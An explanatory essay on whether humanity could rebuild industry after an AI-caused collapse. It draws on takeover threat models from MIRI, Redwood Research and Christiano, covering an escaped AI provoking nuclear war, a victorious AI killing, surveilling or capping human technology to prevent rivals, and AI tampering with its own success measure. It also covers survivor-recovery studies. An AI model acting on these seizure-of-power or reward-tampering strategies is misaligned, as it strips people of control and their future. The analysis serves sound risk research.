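# Rebuilding civilisation after an AI catastrophe, and whether the same catastrophe would happen again

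## What an AI-caused collapse would leave behind

An AI-caused collapse is a hypothetical disaster in which artificial intelligence wrecks industrial civilisation without killing everyone. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger argued that public debate about AI concentrates on two extremes, job losses and human extinction, although the possible disasters are far more varied. After a collapse, it would be uncertain whether the survivors could rebuild industry and knowledge, whether an AI that was still running would stop them, and whether, if they did rebuild, they would end up in the same race to build AI that they could not control.

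### Collapse, recovery and existential catastrophe

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system that is capable enough might gather power, because power helps with almost any goal. In the extreme case, an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, does not count a dictator who rules through obedient AI as a takeover, since a human still controls the systems. It also excludes an AI that acquires its power from people through deals it largely honours.

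Civilisational collapse means a large and lasting loss of the industrial, technical and institutional capacity that supports today's societies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and sets no numerical threshold, so anyone who applies it has to name the functions that matter, such as electricity or fertiliser production, and measure how much of them has been lost. The paper also distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A society might stay poor and low-tech for centuries and still be able to recover. A collapse is irreversible only if the survivors permanently lose the conditions for restoring enough capacity. Failure to recover by a given date does not prove this, so anyone who claims a collapse is irreversible needs to explain what permanently prevents recovery.

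Recovery means regaining roughly today's level of technology, however long that takes. Sienicki and Sienicki define it more loosely, as having enough capacity for a viable human future, which need not reproduce today's institutions or machines. A society that settled permanently at the technical level of 1900 would not meet the first definition but might meet the second.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki list three such outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic means of regaining it. Disempowered people could still be numerous, healthy and rich. These outcomes can overlap, and people can also recover materially from a collapse while remaining disempowered. For example, villagers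 might regain steam power and then electricity under an AI that never again lets them decide anything important.

The bookkeeping for all this is short. Let C be an AI catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be the event that humanity reaches any of the endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

where Q is the probability of avoiding every endpoint once the catastrophe has happened. The last term covers endpoints with no acute disaster, such as a slow handover of decisions to machines. Sienicki and Sienicki supply no values. With invented ones, if C has a 10% chance, a Q of 0.9 makes the first term 1% and a Q of 0.5 makes it 5%.

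Most disagreement about rebuilding is about Q, and over a long horizon Q must also cover what happens after rebuilding. Many writers on humanity's long-term prospects think that humanity is now in a time of perils, when it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. A civilisation that collapses and recovers enters that period again. This second passage is a rerun, and people who rebuild and then lose everything to a new AI have not avoided the endpoint.

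Q is also an average over very different disasters. If governments became good at preventing the recoverable kinds, Q would fall even as total risk fell, because the disasters that remained possible would be the worse ones. A single figure for "the chance of recovery after an AI catastrophe" therefore means little unless one knows which kind of catastrophe it covers.

### Four starting situations

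Four situations cover most of the ground.

| Situation | Who survives | Losses | Is an AI still active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Humans defeat an attempted takeover in a war that ruins infrastructure | Possibly billions, with some governments | Power grids, networks, data centres, perhaps cities | Perhaps, as hidden copies |
| (b) People cause the disaster by using or deploying AI, and no AI holds power afterwards | Depends on the weapon or accident | After a war, cities and harvests; after a pandemic, mostly people and institutions | Not as a power; stray malware or weapons at most |
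| (c) AI wins and some people survive | Those whom the AI spares or misses | Human government, and possibly industry and the biosphere | Yes, and it rules |
| (d) AI wins, then breaks down | Those still alive when it fails | Everything lost in the takeover, plus the systems that the AI was running | Not as a ruler; some machines may run on |

In situation (a), the defeated takeover, the defenders might do much of the damage. Turchin and Denkenberger expect people hunting an escaped AI to use every means they have, including shutting down the internet, cutting electricity worldwide and even launching nuclear strikes. They reason that the AI could add to the damage. Soon after escaping, it would be short of time and not yet vastly more intelligent than its pursuers, so it would use crude methods such as provoking a nuclear war, releasing a simple pathogen or spreading malware through existing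 robots. One motive would be to stop other laboratories from finishing a rival AI. Redwood Research adds that if there were many separate rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one of them gains from mass death.

It might also be hard to confirm that the AI had been defeated. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise, designed by the policy research organisation RAND, in which participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack. In the second turn, set about a week later, they were told that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The spread was part of the script, so the exercise is not evidence of how far real agents would get,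 but it does suggest that a government facing such a spread would struggle to declare the war over. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that switching off one system does not stop a process that runs across many machines, organisations and countries.

Situation (b) covers disasters in which people are in control of the AI. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey, describes three proposed routes from AI to global catastrophe, two of which fit this situation. AI could make warfare more destructive or help a conflict escalate, and it could speed up fields such as biology faster than anyone can understand or govern them. The third route, loss of control over a general AI, leads to the other situations. Turchin and Denkenberger give more mundane examples, such as a mistaken command to a robotic army. Sienicki and Sienicki include careless organisations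 and competitors who deploy systems because their rivals are about to.

What survivors inherit depends heavily on the kind of disaster. A pandemic kills people and leaves factories standing, although ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a scenario in which disease alone causes food, water, power and policing to collapse. Nuclear war burns cities and, if enough smoke reaches the upper atmosphere, ruins harvests for years. One modelling team in his survey estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects much less smoke and a milder outcome. Even the higher estimate allows for nearly three billion survivors, about the world's population in 1960.

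Situation (c) is the ruling AI. Redwood Research's guess is that a takeover brings a 25% chance of extinction, and that about 35% of people die in the remaining 75% of cases, which together come to roughly half of everyone now alive. The group calls these "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and each input is itself a guess about what an AI would want. (Others dispute the matter; a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay, puts the chance of billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%.)

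The 75% includes outcomes in which survivors may be unable to rebuild. Redwood Research counts extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. People living in a shelter while the AI's industry boils the oceans would therefore count as survivors, as would people who agreed to become digital copies of themselves.

Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a milder scenario without a collapse, in which an AI loses interest in humans and moves its activity into space, leaving behind a guardian system that prevents anyone from building another AI or space weapons. Life on Earth could go on much as before, but people would lose the future they might have had in space. They doubt that life would stay comfortable, since humans without AI might be unable to control engineered pathogens, and humans confined to Earth could not build a defence against asteroids.

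In situation (d), the ruling AI fails. Turchin and Denkenberger list many ways this could happen: a bug that testing could not find because the system has too many internal states, a hardware fault that corrupts the description of its goal, conflict between its parts, or tampering with its own measure of success until it stops acting on the world. It might also finish its task and stop, or run down for lack of spare parts and power. They consider a halt this late improbable. If it happened, everything the AI controlled would stop too, including infrastructure people had come to depend on, though military drones might keep operating unsupervised.

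### How the answers differ

After a human-caused disaster (b), rebuilding depends on people, tools, fuel and know-how, and the only opponents are other people. The same is true after a defeated takeover (a) if the victory was complete. If it was not, hidden copies of the AI would need the same power stations and networks that the survivors need to recover, so the survivors might hold back from rebuilding them.

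Under a ruling AI (c), rebuilding would depend much less on coal seams and engineering manuals than on whether the AI allowed it. An AI that blocked rivals would also prevent a second race, but only because the existential catastrophe had already happened. It would count as an existential catastrophe only if the AI's rule were permanent, and people living under it could not tell whether it would last. If the AI broke down after two centuries, their disempowerment would prove temporary, and (c) would become (d). Their descendants would then have to rebuild after generations in which machines ran everything. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that even ordinary delegation can leave people without the knowledge to manage without the system, and two centuries of it would presumably leave them with far less.

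Whether the disaster recurs depends partly on what survivors believe happened. After a defeated takeover, they would probably know that an AI had fought them. After a disaster people caused using AI, they might not blame AI at all, because no system would have escaped human control and a pathogen designed with AI's help still looks like a plague. Identifying the culprit was a problem even in the RAND exercise, which assumed a working government with analysts. Smith and colleagues found that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Survivors of a real collapse would be far less able to identify the cause.

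### Why the evidence is indirect

No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, from AI or anything else. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that the possible causes of human extinction are either historically very rare or without precedent, which leaves deep uncertainty, and the same is true of an AI-caused collapse. Researchers therefore rely on comparisons with other events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects reference classes, sets of past events similar enough to supply a starting probability, while acknowledging that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

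History can mislead as a guide to what an AI-caused collapse would leave behind. One estimate cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey uses the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. A critic replied that this figure ignores how natural threats would interact with the fragilities of modern civilisation. Another estimate in the same survey is that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. This shows that people can survive enormous losses, but the survivors did not depend on an electricity grid, and other continents kept their populations and tools.

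Resource and engineering estimates are more concrete, and specialists can check them today. Examples include how much accessible ore and fuel remains and how long a chip lasts without replacement. But these estimates depend on assumptions about how many people would survive and what they would be trying to do.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) combines such assumptions in simulations of 1,000 years of growth, collapse and recovery, with 200 runs for each scenario. In one set of results, when the recovery fraction (a measure of how far the resource base comes back after a collapse) is 0.15 or lower, civilisation passes through three cycles, because each recovery quickly exhausts what is left. Fast depletion with poor recovery produces as many as eight cycles, while slow depletion with good recovery prevents collapse. The baseline case is close to the boundary between two cycles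 and three, so a modest change in one assumed value can change the number of cycles. Nobody can measure that value before a global collapse, so the model is useful for finding out which assumptions matter but is a poor guide to how many cycles to expect.

This evidence is more relevant to some of the four situations than to others. Wars and plagues are at least partial precedents for a human-caused disaster (b) and for the material side of a defeated takeover (a). There is no precedent for a ruling AI (c), so the case for or against human recovery there rests almost entirely on arguments about what such an AI would want.

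## The case that a victorious AI would never let humans rebuild

If misaligned AI systems win a takeover and keep running, survivors can restore industry only if those systems let them. The main argument that they would not comes from *But why would the AI kill us?*, a short essay by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares asks why a superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses humans at everything, including science and war) would destroy people if it were indifferent to them. He expects extinction and says little about survivors, but one of his reasons for expecting it is also a reason for an AI to stop any survivors from rebuilding.

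### The threat of a second superintelligence

People who have built one superintelligence could build another. Soares argues that humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but a second one with different goals might be a real problem for it. An AI trying to keep control could make all its infrastructure robust against whatever people produce next, or it could stop people from producing anything. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than making the infrastructure that robust. He adds in a footnote that killing them would also be easier than surveillance, which would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while people tried to subvert it.

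In *The Problem*, its statement of its position, MIRI argues that we can predict an AI will seek control and resources without knowing its goal, because power helps with almost any goal. The chess program Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates them. MIRI expects a superintelligence to eliminate potential competitors for the same kind of reason, if it has an easy way to do so permanently.

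Soares notes that his argument assumes an AI that cares nothing for people, and that whether a real one would be like that needs a separate argument. Readers of the essay also questioned whether humans would be a threat worth removing. One observed that a superintelligence is far better than humans at building the next superintelligence, so it has more reason to worry about a successor it builds itself. On that view, a human-built rival matters only while the first AI's dominance is incomplete. Another reader replied that an AI can face both threats at once. That is true, but the threat from humans could still be small. After a collapse, survivors would presumably need decades to make advanced chips again, and an AI that had spent those decades improving itself would be very hard to catch up with. Survivors would be a greater threat to an AI that had stopped improving or had lost most of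 its hardware in the war.

### Industrial expansion

Even an AI with no fear of humans might destroy them, which is why Soares calls the outcome overdetermined. The Sun contains far more energy than the biosphere, but an AI could harvest both, and an indifferent one would have reason to harvest the biosphere if it yielded more energy than collecting it used. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not redone for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. An AI that enclosed the Sun to capture its output would freeze the Earth even if it left the biosphere alone.

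Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a long reply beneath the essay, thinks it much more plausible that rapid industrialisation would wreck the climate as a by-product. In MIRI's version, self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through its waste and heat. Suppose machines started at civilisation's current power use of about 20 terawatts, ran on nuclear fuel and doubled their consumption every month, which is an invented rate. After a year they would release about 80,000 terawatts of heat, roughly two-thirds of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an online explainer, adds that an AI might instead cool its surroundings almost to absolute zero, because cold computers are more efficient.

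Nobody knows whether any AI could expand that quickly. If one could, survivors would have almost no chance to rebuild, because rebuilding would take decades or centuries and they would lose their habitat first. Hiding in a remote valley would not help, because the factories would affect the atmosphere everywhere.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, put the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, the book covers an AI's motive for wiping people out and the hope that it might leave them alone because the universe is so big. On another page of the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone while consuming the Earth for resources, but say they did not mean the book's title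 as a claim of complete certainty.

A common argument is that people might survive superintelligence because some horses survived the motor car. In the supplement's *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those horses either remained useful or had owners who loved them. They think people could not stay useful, because an AI could get more out of the same matter and energy by rearranging it, so the only hope would be that the AI cares about people in particular. Even if an AI did keep humans for their labour, they would be working on its projects rather than rebuilding their own civilisation.

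### What each way of stopping a rival would cost

An AI could prevent humans from building a rival by killing everyone, monitoring everyone, keeping human technology below a certain level, or ignoring remote groups until they became dangerous. Soares compares only killing and surveillance, so much of any assessment of the other two options has to be inference.

Killing everyone would be risky for an AI at the start, but once done it would take no further effort. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that an AI which killed all humans before it could run its entire supply chain would risk destroying itself. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths in a takeover, adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition. Killing everyone is also harder than killing most people, and if a few thousand escaped notice, the AI would again have to decide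 what to do about remote groups.

A slower variant would let people die of old age. In a comment beneath Soares's essay, Greenblatt set aside cases in which an AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan and human civilisation then ends. If an AI prevented births, no humans would be left after about a century, and it would not need to kill anyone. It would have to police everyone until then, so this variant has the drawbacks of both killing and monitoring.

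Estimates differ most on the resources needed to monitor humans. Soares thinks monitoring them would be harder than killing them. One of his readers replied that several superintelligent AI police officers for each human would use little energy compared with what humans need to stay alive. An AI that controlled the solar system would have far more energy than either would require. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 0.8 terawatts, or two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output. Even if the police used a hundred times as much power as the people, they would take less than a trillionth of that output.

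Policing humans would take a much larger share of the power available to an AI that has only captured human infrastructure. The world's power stations now generate about 3.5 terawatts on average. Police that used as much power as the people they watched would consume almost a quarter of that, and a destructive takeover would leave much less power available. Soares's judgement therefore seems more plausible for the first months after a takeover, and his critic's for an AI with an industrial base in space.

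Capping human technology would take less effort, because the AI could watch a few industries and mostly leave people alone. Training a powerful AI with present methods takes large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. MIRI's own policy proposals rely on this, calling for governments to ban the development of superintelligence by tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. A victorious AI could enforce much the same ban by destroying chip factories, seizing existing chips and preventing people from building large power systems. One of Soares's readers similarly argued that an AI could easily take all the graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) without killing their owners.

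To stop humans from building another AI, the victorious AI would not need to forbid farming, steam engines, railways, printing, hospitals or small local power plants. We can only infer where it would draw the line, but there is reason to expect it to ban more than chip factories. Chips are easy to hide, and people might learn to train AI with fewer of them, so banning only chip factories would leave little room for error. Power grids, large smelters and chemical works are easier to see, and a society without them is decades away from making chips. An AI that did not mind keeping people poor might therefore hold them near late-nineteenth-century technology. It would also have to stop them from building weapons that could damage it, especially nuclear ones.

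Another reader thought the simplest option would be to destroy all human technology, since eight billion people with Stone Age tools could not build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader conceded that this might be just as deadly for most people, who depend on a global supply chain for food and other necessities. An AI that suddenly imposed a technological ceiling on today's population would therefore come close to mass killing. If the takeover had already destroyed industry, a ceiling would kill few additional people but would make the collapse permanent.

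Ignoring remote groups would be easy for an AI at first. One reader compared people to ants, which humans find annoying but do not exterminate because it is not worth the effort. A few thousand foragers or farmers are no danger to an AI. Their descendants might be, but the AI would have plenty of time to respond, since a group of 10,000 growing by 1% a year would need more than 1,100 years to reach a billion. A satellite that looked for smoke, lights and large buildings every few years would give ample warning, so in practice ignoring people would mean monitoring them loosely. Rebuilding could go on for centuries before anyone discovered that there was a limit. This option would also leave the most people free to continue if the AI broke down before they reached the limit.

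### How many people the AI might spare

An AI's choice among these options depends partly on whether it has any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if an AI with no such motive held effectively all power, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. His estimates are lower than Soares's because he thinks even a very small motive would usually prevent this.

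Keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. A motive to spare humans could come from the AI's own preferences, or from others, such as aliens it meets later, who want humans to survive and would compensate the AI for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that some small motive exists. He also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would be insufficient, mainly because the AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, might be racing other AIs, or might never get around to so minor a task.

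Greenblatt gives a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. He attributes 15 percentage points of that to industrial expansion, about 5 to the violence of the takeover and about 4 to an AI that actively wants people dead or drastically altered. In a comment beneath Soares's essay, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and he later reduced it to around 20%.

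Christiano's reasoning is similar. He thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability closer to 50% than to 99%. Killing people for what they have would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that human societies willingly spend far more than that on animals, the environment and gods. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh the extra resources, and he does not see how the chance that an AI would care at least slightly could be as low as 10%. He thinks people would more likely die because powerful AIs were fighting each other, or because a weak AI needed to kill to win.

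Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare them, but he denies that this makes the problem easier. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, available online as *Transcript*, he compared slight caring to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. This answers those who expect developers to instil a little care deliberately. It is a weaker answer to Greenblatt and Christiano, who think that a little care might arise by accident or come from outside. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the total chance of even a little care, including the accidental kind, at no more than 10–15%, and thought that training good enough to produce real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

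Another critic of Greenblatt expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Across all futures with superintelligence, whether or not AI takes over, this critic gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, and an 8% chance of something in between. Given a takeover, the critic's expected death toll is about 89% of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

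The critic doubts that billions would die passively while the rest lived on. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise very sharply, and compares this with airliner crashes, which rarely kill a middling share of passengers. The comparison illustrates the claim but cannot support it, because investigators know the range of speeds and angles at which aircraft crash and nobody knows the corresponding range for AI. The point about resistance is stronger. If enough people survived to restore industry, there would also be enough to resist, so an AI might not leave that many alive.

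### Sparing lives and permitting redevelopment

Greenblatt estimates that 75% of AI takeovers would not cause human extinction, and that in those cases about 65% of people would survive on average, or roughly five billion today. Some survivors might be confined to shelters, and all would live under AI systems that held effectively all power, so none of these figures is a probability that people could rebuild.

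The argument from cheapness also works against the survivors. Suppose that people who were free to redevelop had a probability p of building a rival that cost the AI a share L of its resources, and that preventing this would cost a share c. An AI with a slight concern for human lives and none for human freedom would do better by suppressing redevelopment whenever

p × L > c

If prevention would take a billionth of the AI's resources and a rival would take half of everything, prevention is worthwhile when the chance of humans producing a rival exceeds two in a billion. Christiano similarly estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. He offers this as a reason why a powerful AI need not kill people, but security against a rival would presumably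 include limits on what people could build.

The inequality could fail in two ways. If the AI were so far ahead that no human project could ever trouble it, p × L would be practically zero and policing would be pointless. Or the AI might value human freedom or prosperity as well as survival, and might then accept a small risk or look for a gentler way to remove it, such as supplying people with advanced machines that it controlled. The reader who proposed the AI police thought that an AI could easily avoid confining people to low technology. Soares gave a low probability to a future in which humanity survives but stays "shackled forever to a low tech level", because he expected no one to survive.

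A society under a generous AI might therefore regain today's technology and still have no say in what happened outside its allotment. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such a future, in which people make their own decisions and may live as well as is physically possible within the resources a superintelligence assigns them. They would have recovered materially, but the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe if they could never renegotiate the allotment.

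Yudkowsky and Soares think the arrangement would probably be worse. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight care it had for people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit humans too. It might also separate people so that they could not kill each other, or govern them for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s. In these examples people survive, but the AI decides how they live. Yudkowsky and Soares offer them as illustrations and do not predict any of them.

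### An AI that has not fully won

An AI with incomplete control has the strongest motive to suppress humans. Greenblatt notes that after a partial takeover, an AI might improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people, because they would still pose a slight threat. Christiano thinks a weak AI might find it hard to be sure that humans were harmless without killing them, or might carry out threats to make them back down. A secure AI could tolerate a human power station because it could remove the station later, but an AI that might lose the next war could not take that risk.

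The case is less clear if several AIs share power. A superintelligence built by humans would then be only one more competitor, but each AI would have less to spare for people, and a few days' advantage could decide how much each controlled. Playing the AIs against one another might not work either. One participant in the debate over Soares's essay noted that colonial powers fought each other constantly and still subdued the people they colonised.

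An insecure AI would also depend more on people. If it could not yet run its own supply chain, it would need human workers to make its chips and keep its power on, yet those are the industries it has most reason to keep out of human control. It would probably try to keep the plants under guard, with the workers inside and everyone else shut out. It could then suppress rebuilding only for as long as it could keep both its workers and its machines going.

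## The case that survivors would rebuild industry

If no AI prevents rebuilding, its success depends on how many people survive, what they inherit and how much time they have. In chapter 6 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of humanity, leaving eight million people. He puts the chance that their descendants would regain today's technology at well over 95%.

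Eight million is close to the number of people alive when farming began, but MacAskill's survivors would have a large head start on the first farmers. They would have crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed, machines to take apart, and libraries. Many of them would already know how to farm. They would also have plenty of time, since people went from the first farms to the first factories in little more than 10,000 years, and species typically last much longer than that. MacAskill's main reservation is that industrial societies are burning the most easily mined coal.

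Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, made the argument in more detail in two studies. MacAskill advised her on the project, so his confidence and hers come partly from the same work and are not independent support.

### Whether the survivors would die out

In her first study, she asks how likely a collapse would be to kill all the remaining people within about a generation. By collapse she means that almost all the world's governments and industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems stop working at once for more than six months. She considers three disasters, and MacAskill's scenario of 8 million survivors falls between the last two.

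| Immediate deaths | People left | Other damage | Extinction within a generation, in Rodriguez's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

(One sentence of the study calls extinction "fairly likely" in the last case, which a reader took to be a slip, because it contradicts what she writes elsewhere.)

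Survivors would at first live on what remained in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term she takes from the science writer Lewis Dartnell, and it would be shortest if most people survived. Her study estimates that the leftovers would feed billions of people for several months to a year. In a podcast interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said the food would last only a few days to a couple of weeks if half of humanity had died. Neither figure includes livestock, which one reader thought could supply hundreds of billions of daily rations. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years if nothing spoiled, so they would run out only through spoilage.

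During that time, people would have to learn to produce food or join others who already could. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez thinks that even if only a tenth of them could carry on after the first disaster, more than 50 million people would have the skills and resources to survive.

She expects that if the first disaster did cause a collapse, people would fight over the remaining food until only 10 to 100 million were left. The same reader strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land. Agriculture is also only about 5% of the world economy, so the reader expected plenty of spare workers. Another reader replied that industry would collapse because workers would stay at home in a pandemic that severe. The dispute hardly affects the risk of extinction, since 10 million people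 are more than enough to continue the species. It matters much more for industry, which needs far more people and skills than survival does.

A nuclear winter would make farming impossible in many places, though not everywhere. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, the Northern Hemisphere cools by 10 to 30°C but the Southern Hemisphere cools by only 5 to 10°C, and places there such as New Zealand and Australia could probably still grow food. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after such disasters, told Rodriguez that he does not expect the population to fall too low to recover. He later commented beneath the study that the probability of extinction is still not negligible.

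For humanity to die out, every group of survivors has to fail. If there are n groups, each with a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is

q^n

Rodriguez applies this to 8 million survivors, MacAskill's number, using a deliberately pessimistic q of 99%. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group fails is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. The last two figures are high only because q stays at 99% regardless of group size. Rodriguez finds it implausible that a million people would have only a 1% chance of leaving any descendants.

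Rodriguez's result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 5% chance of something killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% however many groups there were. After an AI catastrophe, an engineered pathogen that persisted in animals could be such a threat. She acknowledges that her figures would be too low if the groups' fates were linked, for example by climate or shared trauma, but she thinks scattered groups would mostly face different droughts, storms and outbreaks.

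Rodriguez estimates that a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people could continue the species, and notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at some point as the number of survivors falls from 80,000 to 8,000. Even with 800,000 survivors, if they were scattered in bands of ten, each band would on average have to search an area the size of Oxfordshire to meet another.

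She logged between 13 and 23 hours on the study's sections and drew mostly on popular books, reports, some academic papers and conversations with experts. She calls the study a first step. One gap concerns weapons. She doubts that people who could barely feed themselves could use nuclear or biological weapons, but a reader replied that they would not stay in that condition. They might regain the means to launch old weapons before rebuilding any of the treaties and chains of command that restrain their use.

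### How rebuilding would proceed

Farming comes first, because a farmer who grows a surplus frees other people for other work. Rodriguez's second study, which covers the longer term, takes its practical steps from *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology from scratch by Dartnell, who supervised both of her studies. Survivors could get nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and some phosphorus from crushed bones, and they could rotate crops to keep the soil fertile. Seed banks would give them varieties that breed true from year to year. If they did this well, their farming would reach roughly the level of Britain's after its agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people.

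Survivors could improve their workshops in a similar way. A simple kiln can fire bricks good enough to build a hotter kiln, and repeating this eventually gives a kiln hot enough to make cast iron. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, and others have since done the same. Salvage would also let survivors skip some slow steps. Engineers took 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision metal screw, but a survivor who found a good one could use it to cut more. Ruined cities would provide metal to melt down, so survivors would not need to smelt ore at first.

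Spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire produces electricity. During the war in Bosnia, civilians made floating river generators from old car alternators. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it. According to Rodriguez, the average European's way of life uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average American's about 90,000, so the windmill would support roughly one person at today's standard. Survivors could therefore have some power quite soon, but returning to present levels would take an enormous amount of building and fuel.

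They would also need many more people. Eight million people who increase by 1% a year reach 8 billion in

ln(1,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 694 years

At 2.2%, the record rate of the 1960s, it would take about 320 years. At 0.1%, the growth rate Wiblin used for hunter-gatherers in the interview, it would take about 7,000.

Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that farming populations grew at 1% a year, but that looks far too high as a long-run average. If the world had about 10 million people in 8000 BC and a billion in 1800, growth averaged less than 0.05% a year. One per cent is more like the rate in a boom. Official counts in China, which Rodriguez cites, rose from 6.2 million households in 980 to 17.5 million in 1101, or nearly 0.9% a year. A surviving population with most of the world's farmland to choose from might grow that quickly for a long time, and it would not need to reach 8 billion to have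 factories. The world had about 800 million people when Britain began to industrialise, and reaching that number would take around 460 years at 1%.

### Whether industry would arise a second time

Rodriguez starts the second study by assuming, pessimistically, that the survivors fail to restore industry within their lifetimes and that their descendants lose farming too and return to hunting and gathering. They would then need second agricultural and industrial revolutions.

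Rodriguez is confident about farming, which she expects to return within years wherever the climate allows. People in several separate regions began to farm within about 5,000 years of each other, after the climate settled at the end of the last glacial period some 11,700 years ago. This suggests that farming needs a stable climate and not much luck. A reader pointed out that it also needs suitable plants. If the catastrophe wiped out the grass family, which includes wheat, rice and maize, survivors would lose the crops that supported every early farming civilisation except the one in the Andes.

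The Industrial Revolution began independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. This could mean that it needed a very rare combination of conditions, or that it spread too quickly to begin twice. By then, goods and ideas travelled so widely that other countries could copy Britain before they had time to industrialise on their own.

Economic historians disagree about how lucky Britain was to industrialise. Some think a growing population with money to spend was enough to start industrialisation. On that view, Rome could have industrialised in the first century, when it had a growing population, widespread trade, rising coal use and property rights. Song China came even closer. Between 960 and 1127, its people invented movable type, the blast furnace, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machines, and food production rose faster than the population. Growth stalled in the thirteenth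 century, when the dynasty fell.

Other historians add that an industrial society needed cheap natural resources, which Rome and the European empires extracted from the lands they ruled. A third group thinks that industrialisation also required institutions and a culture that rewarded invention. One account in this group begins with the Black Death, which made workers scarce and wages high. High wages and cheap coal together gave employers a reason to replace labour with machines. But other European countries also suffered the plague and did not industrialise first, and the economic historian Gregory Clark found that the plague's effect on wages had disappeared within a century.

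If the Song boom ended because of war and politics, a rebuilt society would have several chances to industrialise, and bad luck would delay it by centuries at most. If the Song lacked something that only Britain had, the delay could be much longer. More details about Rome or China cannot settle this, because nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened.

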